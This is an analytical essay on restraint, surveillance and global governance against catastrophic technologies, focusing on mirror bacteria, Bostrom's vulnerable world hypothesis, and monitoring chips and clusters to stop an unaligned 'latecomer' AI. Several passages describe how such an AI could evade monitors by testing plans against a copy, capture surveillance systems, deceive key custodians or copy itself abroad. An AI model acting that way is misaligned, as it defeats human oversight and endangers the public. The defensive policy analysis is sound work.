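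In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They included two Nobel laureates and some scientists who had spent years working towards mirror life. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away.

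Immune systems identify invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognize mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that the bacteria could therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species, including humans. Masks would help much less than in the earlier example, because people could keep catching the disease from their surroundings even if they never infected one another.

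Nobody can test the danger of mirror bacteria directly without making one, so the warning rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on general biological principles. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* mentions that a mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that its reversed structure might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. A mirror bacterium could be harmless, but the warning is specific enough for researchers to examine each step of the argument.

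This catastrophe would also be hard to cause today. Scientists can't make all of the necessary mirror molecules, and nobody has built even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from nonliving parts. The concern is that the first success would make later ones much easier. An article in Think Global Health argues that developers could build in safety features, but that someone with moderate training could remove them.

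### What restraint has achieved

Scientists responded quickly to the warning. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created without convincing evidence that it is safe. In June, more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Particle News reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms, and that the US National Science Foundation gave two related grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019, before the warning. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of a charity set up to discuss the risks, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

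Governments have moved more slowly. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for several kinds of biological research. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* quotes a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

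The policy doesn't make mirror life illegal. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that no government has yet passed a law against it, and that rules for privately funded research would need Congress's approval. Scientists disagree about whether it is too early for a ban.

The wider policy, which covers all pathogens, shows how such rules can hold up useful research. Forty projects that the American government paused in 2025 will stay paused, and about half of them relate to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter control of dangerous research, told Huxiu's source that the vague wording could make the policy too loose or too strict. A narrow ban on building mirror organisms would stop much less useful work. Individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be valuable as drugs,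 could remain legal.

It is hard to tell how complete the restraint is. Those writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. Some of those statements may predate the warning. Kalra and colleagues also expect that some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warning or believe they can control the risk.

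Kalra and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, argue that prevention has to happen before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to promise never to develop one, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work closely with China on shared restraint. They consider secrecy impractical and destabilizing because the materials and skills exist in many countries. A public warning about mirror bacteria lets scientists persuade one another to stop, and it gives little help to anyone trying to make them as long as the remaining work is so difficult. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, by contrast, explaining the danger would have told people how to cause it.

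Restraint delays the point when anyone can use a dangerous technology, but it doesn't provide a defence. It works best while the research is expensive, few people can do it and most of them agree that it is dangerous. Mirror life meets these conditions today. But if any trained biologist could use a dangerous method next week, a public appeal for restraint might do more harm than good.

An unaligned AI would not feel bound by what scientists had agreed, but their restraint could still hinder it by leaving the difficult steps undone. Suppose making a mirror bacterium takes 1,000 years of expert work, and the AI can do the work of 100 experts. It would need ten years starting from nothing, but only one if other laboratories had already completed 90 per cent of the work while developing drugs. Both times would be longer in practice because experiments have to happen in a certain order, but the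 earlier progress would still save the AI a lot of time.

What a ban covers therefore matters more than its general aim. A ban on only the final organism would leave useful medical research alone but let others complete most of the steps a latecomer would need. Extending it to long mirror DNA or the machinery that cells use to make proteins would keep more of the barriers in place but hinder medical research more. The Think Global Health article does not settle where the line should be. Kalra and colleagues warn that there are few reliable early signs that someone is close to making a mirror organism, so even a well-drawn ban would be hard to enforce by waiting for evidence of a violation.

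## How much surveillance would the argument require?

Scientists' restraint may be enough to hold back mirror bacteria for now, but Bostrom is more worried about a dangerous technology that is easy to use, has no defence and takes everyone by surprise. He considers four ways to stabilize a world with such a danger: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks only the last two could work against most vulnerabilities.

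A general halt to invention is unrealistic, so Bostrom favours narrower limits on technology. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. But narrow limits help only when somebody knows beforehand which research to avoid.

Changing people's motives does little against the apocalyptic residual, since one remaining person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It also helps little when the damage comes from many people each doing a little harm. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to hold out for 2 per cent, that would prevent disaster only if the saving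 fell between the old threshold and 2 per cent. For AIs, changing motives means alignment, which has already failed for the latecomer.

Bostrom finds narrower measures just as limited. Secrecy and controls on materials can fail, as they did in his "easy nukes" thought experiment, and attempts to hold back bird flu research may have drawn attention to it.

A state that could reliably stop any act that nearly everyone opposes would not need a separate solution for each new danger, but it would still have to recognize the act. A camera might show someone arranging glass, metal and a battery, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that these can make a weapon. Bostrom accepts that the chance of stopping an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and how much they resemble innocent behaviour. So if a latecomer finds a method that the incumbents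 have never thought of, even very good surveillance might miss it. Policing also has to work in every country, which is why the argument calls for global governance.

### The panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer", who can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, such as most buildings and vehicles.

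The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and AIs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what a government could do with such a system.

He also mentions milder versions. A hundred random citizens could watch an anonymous recording and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. Or only people on a list of "heightened concern" might have to wear tags.

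If the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, Bostrom writes, watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He assumes the $140 figure rather than estimating it from a design. The calculation below repeats his with population and output figures for 2019 and 2026. The 2026 population comes from the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and the output figures for both years come from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Purchasing-power parity adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries.

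| | 2019 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.15 trillion |
| World output at market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $126.3 trillion |
| Cost as a share of that output | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| World output at purchasing-power parity | $140.6 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| Cost as a share of that output | 0.8% | 0.5% |

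When Bostrom published the paper, his claim was true at purchasing-power parity but not at market exchange rates. It now holds on both measures, but partly because inflation has raised the dollar value of output while the $140 has stayed the same. If the price were 30 per cent higher, at $182, the system would cost about 1.2 per cent of output at market rates and 0.7 per cent at purchasing-power parity. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, and purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

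Either way, the world could afford the surveillance, but some countries couldn't. Where output is $1,000 a person, spending $140 a person would take 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay or leave large areas unwatched.

The cost also depends on how often the software flags something for human review. If each person triggers one two-minute review a month, the world would need about 1.8 million full-time officers. At one review per waking hour, it would need nearly 900 million. Bostrom thinks the system could save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, but that is plausible only if reviews are rare.

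### What to watch when the attacker is an AI

The panopticon monitors people through the tags they wear, but a latecomer has no body to wear one. Bostrom argues that strong surveillance of physical space would also cover computers, because the authorities could see everything people type and have on their screens. This works only when a person is at the keyboard. Programs can send each other instructions without displaying anything, so the tags would reveal a latecomer only through the people who helped it.

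The incumbents would do better to watch something the latecomer needs. How many people this affects depends on the minimum hardware and outside help the latecomer needs.

| What the latecomer needs | What the incumbents have to watch | Who comes under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips to train on | Large computing clusters | Owners of big data centres |
| A copy of an existing AI | Model weights (the trained parameters) | Companies that hold them and their staff |
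| Rented computers to run on | Running agents | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Special materials or skilled workers | Laboratories and suppliers | Researchers, manufacturers and contractors |
| Only ordinary computers and common materials | Everyone, and every capable computer | Everyone |

Large clusters are the easiest to watch. Suppose an AI takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a high-end chip of 2023. Training then takes about 8,000 chip-years, which is 32,000 chips running for three months. With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts. The power lines and cooling equipment for a site that size are hard to hide.

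Weights are much easier to hide because they are only data, but their owner can make them slow to steal. If the weights take up a terabyte and the building's outgoing connection can carry only ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to get them out. Guarding the original doesn't help once someone has stolen or published the weights.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and use AIs to look for dangerous behaviour among running agents. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that this is difficult, since OpenAI failed to keep even its own test agents apart. A latecomer who rented computers under a false name would have more privacy than those agents had.

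If the latecomer needs outside help, watching suppliers may be more reliable than watching AIs. Bostrom suggests tracking important biological materials and equipment, requiring biotechnology suppliers to know their customers, and expanding background checks for some laboratory staff. Screening DNA orders is a similar measure. These checks also work against human attackers and affect far fewer people than the panopticon would. He warns that they cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

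These checks don't all have to succeed. If every workable attack needs a rare material, reliable control of that material is enough, even if anyone can run the AI at home. Surveillance of everyone is necessary only if the attacker can avoid all the narrower checks, which requires both cheap hardware and an attack that uses common materials or none. The vulnerable world hypothesis allows for this case, but the biological and cyber evidence doesn't show that it holds today.

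### Who watches the chips now?

Existing laws rely mostly on developers to report their own activities. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of new models of this kind have had to notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

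A latecomer's makers might not report, so engineers have proposed ways to get evidence from the hardware. The simplest shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted its secret key and is answering from elsewhere.

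US senators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, had built software to do this, which customers could choose to install. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they wouldn't reveal what a chip was computing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the developer's account of the training, rerunning small parts of the training to do so. If a secret project used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of about 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including one of them. If it used 100 chips out of ten million, the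 sample would have to be about 460,000 for the same chance.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. They think the methods could eventually provide substantial redundancy, but many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested. Their analysis covers AI projects with thousands of high-end chips, so it is more useful for monitoring rival incumbents than for finding a small latecomer.

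New features also don't change the chips people already own. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, and every new chip from now on has a monitoring device. After three years, seven-eighths of the stock would have one. The rest would be all the chips that exist today, minus any that had worn out, and a latecomer would look there for computing power.

### How cheaper training weakens the checks

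Estimates of the yearly drop in the compute needed to train an equally capable AI ranged from about threefold to sixtyfold. The next table applies three of these rates to the AI that takes 32,000 chips three months to train, ignoring improvements in the chips themselves.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
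| 6-fold | 5,300 | 900 | 150 |
| 20-fold | 1,600 | 80 | 4 |

After three years, a project that once needed a large data centre fits into a few rooms at the sixfold rate, or into a single server at the twentyfold rate. Regulators with a fixed threshold would soon miss it. They could lower the threshold every year, but would then have to inspect more and more universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists. Helen Toner's imaginary nuclear technology, which needs less uranium each year, leads to the same problem.

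Open-weight models make surveillance harder, because retraining one takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. But a latecomer would still need a lot of hardware to run thousands of copies of itself, and an AI with 100 chips can do far less at once than one with 100,000. Watching large clusters could therefore keep a latecomer small even when it can no longer prevent one from being built. This would help against slow, labour-intensive attacks, but not against a catastrophe that a few copies could easily cause.

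For now, there is a good case for monitoring large clusters, because monitoring them intrudes on few people and might add months or years to the incumbents' lead. But it would be a mistake to rely on this monitoring as a permanent defence.

### Eight million false alarms

Any system that looks for rare attackers among ordinary people will accuse many innocent ones. Take the earlier figure of 8,000 would-be attackers among 8 billion people. Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

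True alarms: 8,000 × 0.99 = 7,920

False alarms: 7,999,992,000 × 0.001 ≈ 8 million

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the residual is a hundred times smaller, the system still produces 8 million false alarms but only 79 true ones.

Bostrom suggests that frightened governments might lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system in this example fails even that standard, because it flags about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. To meet the standard, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

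A false alarm could lead to an investigation rather than prison. If each investigation costs $1,000, then 8 million of them cost $8 billion, less than 1 per cent of the panopticon's yearly budget. But the total cost depends on the period the error rate covers. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people every day, it produces about 2.9 billion false alarms a year, and investigating them costs more than twice as much as the rest of the system.

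The 80 attackers it misses may be a worse problem. If each has a 5 per cent chance of destroying a city, they would destroy four cities on average. If each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a disease that devastates civilization, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 per cent. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the system could miss only about 0.2 attackers on average, which means catching about 99.9975 per cent of them.

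### Would AI reviewers solve the problem?

AIs could examine every alarm closely. Suppose a second reviewer dismisses 99.9 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 99 per cent of the true ones. About 8,000 false alarms and 7,841 true ones remain, so each remaining alarm has roughly an even chance of being real. But the second review can't recover the 80 attackers that the first stage missed, and it wrongly releases another 79, which raises the total missed to 159.

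This calculation is optimistic because it treats the two reviewers' mistakes as independent, when two AIs watching the same recording may both misunderstand it. If one false alarm in 100 looks dangerous to every reviewer, perhaps because the person is a chemist or a pest controller, 80,000 innocent people remain under suspicion no matter how many AIs review the recordings. Different evidence, such as a purchase record or a conversation with the person, would help more than another review of the same recording.

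A capable latecomer with a copy of the monitoring AI could also test its plans against it in private. If 1 per cent of possible plans escape detection, an AI that tests 1,000 different plans is almost certain to find one that does. A 99 per cent catch rate that seems impressive against human amateurs would therefore offer little protection against such an AI. The incumbents could keep the monitor secret and change it often, but a latecomer that began as one of their own systems might already know how it worked.

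In other ways, AI suspects are easier to deal with than people. The owner of a suspicious agent can pause it, copy it and test the copy in many situations. An innocent agent loses nothing comparable to a person's year in prison. If a billion agents are running, the same 0.1 per cent error rate would produce a million false alarms, but each might cause only a short delay. The incumbents can therefore tolerate far more false alarms when monitoring computers than when monitoring people, which is another reason to start with computers.

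### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger before building something as intrusive as a panopticon could leave too little time. Building one would take years, and people could need protection much sooner than that after a warning. They could even need it before most of them know why, if people deny the danger or if nobody can explain it in public without giving the method away.

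In the earlier race model, surveillance is a defence with a closing time, the delay between finding a danger and blocking it. Suppose the incumbents have a half-year lead and search ten times as fast as the latecomer. If they begin a five-year surveillance project only when they find the danger, the latecomer has about a 99 per cent chance of finding it before the system is running. If they have already built the system and can switch it on in a week, the chance is under 0.1 per cent. Both figures assume that the system works perfectly once it is on, which the false-alarm calculation gives good reason to doubt.

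Bostrom therefore considers developing the surveillance capacity in advance but using it well below its full extent. People would keep much of their privacy in everyday life, and the government would increase surveillance only in an emergency.

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's objection to this idea. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when less scrupulous people took power. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

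If the chance that somebody uses the surveillance system to impose a tyranny is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance over 50 years is about 5 per cent. Whether this risk is worth accepting depends on the chance that a danger only such a system could stop will arise in the same 50 years. Bostrom argues that a careful project in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could take the place of a worse one that a government started in a panic. But a government in a panic could also take over the careful project and remove its limits.

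A reserve system is also hard to test, because its operators can't learn how often it raises false alarms or misses attackers unless they run it on real people. Thorough testing would therefore mean watching the public before any emergency, but without it the operators may discover only during an emergency that the system doesn't work.

A reserve for computing might be less intrusive because it would not require cameras in people's homes. Governments could require large clusters to have a tested way of stopping particular kinds of work, and use it only when they found a dangerous AI. However, someone who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could disable the incumbents' defences, so it would need to be as secure as the AIs themselves.

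### Letting inspectors see only what they need

A police dog that smells explosives alerts its handler that a suitcase may contain a bomb, but reveals nothing about the letters or clothes inside. Structured transparency applies this idea to information systems. Bostrom describes a system that can operate only if several independent parties agree, and that gives each official only the information needed for a legitimate decision. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into five parts: keeping the original data private, limiting what the answers reveal, checking that the data are genuine, checking that the answers are correct, and controlling who may use the system for what.

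Suppose a government wants to know whether any data centre has trained an AI above an agreed size without a licence. One possible design would work like this:

1. A sealed device next to the chips measures how much computing each job uses and encrypts the measurements at once.
2. Five custodians each hold a share of the key. They might be a court, the data centre's owner, an auditor who answers to parliament, a civil-liberties group and a foreign inspectorate.
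3. An inspector submits a precise question, such as whether any unlicensed job exceeded 10²⁶ operations.
4. If at least three custodians approve, a sealed computer uses their shares to read the measurements, and gives the inspector only "yes" or "no".
5. The computer adds the question to a permanent record, which the custodians publish after a delay.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. The secret key, s, is a number on a curve with the equation:

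y = s + bx + cx²

The numbers b and c are random, and each custodian receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and with it the value of s at x = 0. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of s, so two dishonest custodians learn nothing. (In practice, the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock.)

If each custodian independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single custodian. If the rule required all five, the chance of abuse would fall to 0.001 per cent. But if each custodian also had a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, the system would fail in 41 per cent of emergencies. With the three-of-five rule, it would fail in only 0.9 per cent.

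These figures depend on the custodians being independent. A government that could replace all five could obtain the key without breaking the cryptography, and an AI that was very good at deception might persuade three of them that an emergency was real. The cryptography also protects only encrypted data. It can't detect that an owner has bypassed the measuring device, or that the device's maker has hidden a backdoor in it. An inspector who is allowed to ask a million yes-or-no questions can also reconstruct much of the private information from the answers.

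The design works much better for computing clusters than for people. A device can measure the size of a training project, but to judge whether someone is preparing a catastrophe, software would have to interpret a large part of that person's life. That person would still have to live in front of a camera, even if the inspector saw only a one-word result.

Nielsen is repelled by the panopticon but thinks people shouldn't dismiss the idea reflexively. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while keeping liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some practical, since nobody can prove a theorem about a whole society. He prefers this aim to provably safe AI because safe designs protect people only if everyone who builds powerful AI uses them. He also thinks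 surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is.

He is encouraged that most surveillance organisations have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives and have often faced no competition. If designers have hardly tried these safeguards, adding them might prevent many of the worst abuses. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Apple can't arrest its customers and they can switch to another company, whereas the panopticon would have police and people couldn't leave. Oversight may also have been rare because people who control surveillance usually manage to avoid it, which would be less encouraging.

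### The case against the panopticon

Critics can accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still argue that the surveillance proposed as a remedy would make the world more vulnerable.

Bostrom lists several ways the surveillance system could go wrong. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and even without a dictator, an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. People who know that somebody may examine everything they do could become cautious and conventional, which would harm science and politics even if no official misused a recording. The argument for the panopticon supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. But cameras that can detect bomb-making can also detect a union meeting, and a later government could change the list of prohibited acts with a software update.

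Incomplete coverage would reduce the benefits of surveillance more than its harms. If the system covered 99 per cent of humanity, 82 million people would remain unwatched. Anyone planning a catastrophe would try to move to the uncovered places, so the system would provide much less than 99 per cent of the protection of full coverage, even though 99 per cent of people would have given up their privacy.

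Surveillance could also make other vulnerabilities worse. Bostrom notes that in the past, states with more control over their people fought the bloodiest wars, since they could tax, conscript and persuade more effectively. He thinks stronger domestic policing could easily increase the danger of conflict between states unless they had reliable ways of settling disputes. He also allows that leaders with such powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions about new technology.

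An unaligned AI that captured the system would gain most of what it lacked as a latecomer. It would know where the defenders were, which laboratories had useful materials and whom it could blackmail. It could hide its own helpers from the reviewers and send the police after people who had noticed something wrong. The AI might not have to control the freedom officers if they trusted the software's alerts. Without the panopticon, a latecomer would have to build such a network itself, with few resources and a high risk of discovery.

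Suppose the yearly chance of devastation is 1 per cent without the system, and the system cuts this to 0.1 per cent as long as the incumbents control it. If the yearly chance of a capture that leads to devastation is 0.5 per cent, the total is about 0.6 per cent, and the system is still worth having on this measure alone. If that chance is above 0.9 per cent, the system increases the risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate for any of these numbers. But defenders have been slow to repair even important software, and a system with billions of cameras would have a lot of software to repair.

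Aligned incumbents might protect the surveillance system better than any human organisation could, but they would have to protect it against both outsiders and their own operators for as long as the vulnerability lasted. Monitoring chips, laboratories and people through separate systems, each with its own software and custodians, would limit what an intruder gained from any one of them. The separation would also make it harder for the defenders to notice a plan whose parts looked harmless in each system.

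## What kind of global governance would it require, and what would that risk?

Even excellent policing protects a country only from attacks prepared inside its borders. Bostrom gives the example of a disease that could kill billions after a single release. One state without adequate safeguards would then endanger all the others, even if it was well run and had rejected them because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, although the danger to other countries would be far greater.

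The United Nations has 193 members. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its safeguards working for a year, the chance that all do is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. For that chance to reach 99 per cent, each state would have to be 99.995 per cent reliable.

A human attacker has to travel to a poorly guarded country, but an AI can copy itself there over the internet. It might also find a government willing to protect it in return for money or weapons. However, the country must have the hardware the AI needs. If that is a large computing cluster, only ten countries have one, and each is 99 per cent likely to guard its own successfully, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all ten will. If an attack takes less hardware, more countries will have enough for one, so more governments will have to cooperate.

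Bostrom's argument requires global governance only for problems between states where failure would devastate civilization, such as preventing wars between great powers or controlling the most dangerous technologies. This is narrower than world government in the usual sense, because states could go on disagreeing about trade and most other things. Bostrom adds that the argument does not require the means to be fully legitimate. Some very bad arrangements could therefore satisfy it.

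### Four ways to cover every country

States could sign a treaty with inspections, submit to a single dominant power, create a world authority, or have aligned AIs enforce rules that the states had agreed on. The times in the table are rough judgments.

| Form | Who must consent | How fast it could act | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | Every state that could host a latecomer | Years to negotiate, then weeks or months to deal with a violation | A member cheats or leaves, and a latecomer can use the gap |
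| One dominant power | Only that power, though rivals may fight to stop it | Days, once it is dominant | Nobody outside can correct its mistakes or remove its leaders |
| World authority | At least the great powers, which must give up their vetoes | Perhaps decades to create, then days | Whoever captures it controls every country |
| Aligned AIs enforcing agreed rules | The states that write the rules and give the AIs their powers | Years to agree, then seconds | The AIs enforce a bad rule everywhere, or obey someone who has changed their instructions |

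A dominant power, a world authority or a group of enforcing AIs might become a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. An ordinary treaty doesn't create a singleton, because its members can leave.

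Treaties have had mixed results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and still only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Bostrom's main example is nuclear disarmament, where decades of effort produced only limited cuts, even though both superpowers recognized the danger of annihilation and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming. He also points out that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind.

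Bostrom says that one superpower could in theory provide enough global governance, if it could impose a solution on all other countries in a sufficiently dire emergency. It would not have to run those countries the rest of the time. Incumbents who held 99 per cent of the world's resources and acted together could be such a power. But other states might attack a rising power before it became dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An attempt to gain dominance could therefore start the kind of war that global governance is meant to prevent.

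The best-known attempt to create a world authority over a dangerous technology was the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed that an international body control the dangerous stages of nuclear production and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. A similar authority over AI would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first. Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rearmed, but then everyone would have to trust the people in command of them.

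Aligned AIs might make agreements easier to keep. Two rival governments could jointly build an AI, each examine its training, and give it only the power to shut down unlicensed computing clusters. It could act within seconds, and neither government would have to let in the other's inspectors. But each would need to be sure the other hadn't secretly trained the AI to favour its own side, and nobody yet has a reliable test for this. A mistaken shutdown could also disable hospitals, or the incumbents' own defences, before any person had looked at the evidence.

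### How far current proposals and agreements go

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain states. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals can sabotage the project with anything from secret cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

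This could restrain a government that has large data centres to lose, but it does little against a small latecomer in an unknown location. It is also incompatible with governance by a dominant power, since it is meant to stop any state from becoming dominant. Against terrorists and small pariah states, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nonproliferation, which means tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into AIs. They argue that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. But a latecomer might find shelter in a pariah state, whose government has little reason to help enforce these controls.

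MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that comes much closer to what the argument requires. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would reduce the computing power needed for training. Without that restriction, if the computing power needed for the same result fell sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve as much after three years as one of 2 × 10²⁶ does today, which is above the threshold in California's law.

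MIRI aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely, but in this scenario aligned AIs already hold most of the world's resources. The treaty would therefore have to exempt the incumbents' AIs while banning everyone else's. Other states would be much less likely to sign, and those that did would be accepting the incumbents as a dominant power.

The United States and China have agreed to far less. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

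According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future US-China talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Those subjects are close to the latecomer problem. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

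Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI take major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Such a rule might make accidental war less likely, but it would not apply to a latecomer that belonged to neither army.

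The two governments also want different things. China favours a central role for the United Nations, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That same week, the US imposed nonproliferation without its rival's consent when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

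An incident channel could still help if an AI escaped in one country and spread to the other, because an early warning might save the defenders hours or days. But it gives neither government the right to inspect or stop anything, and it leaves out the rest of the world.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers companies. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers: controls on each company's models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests.

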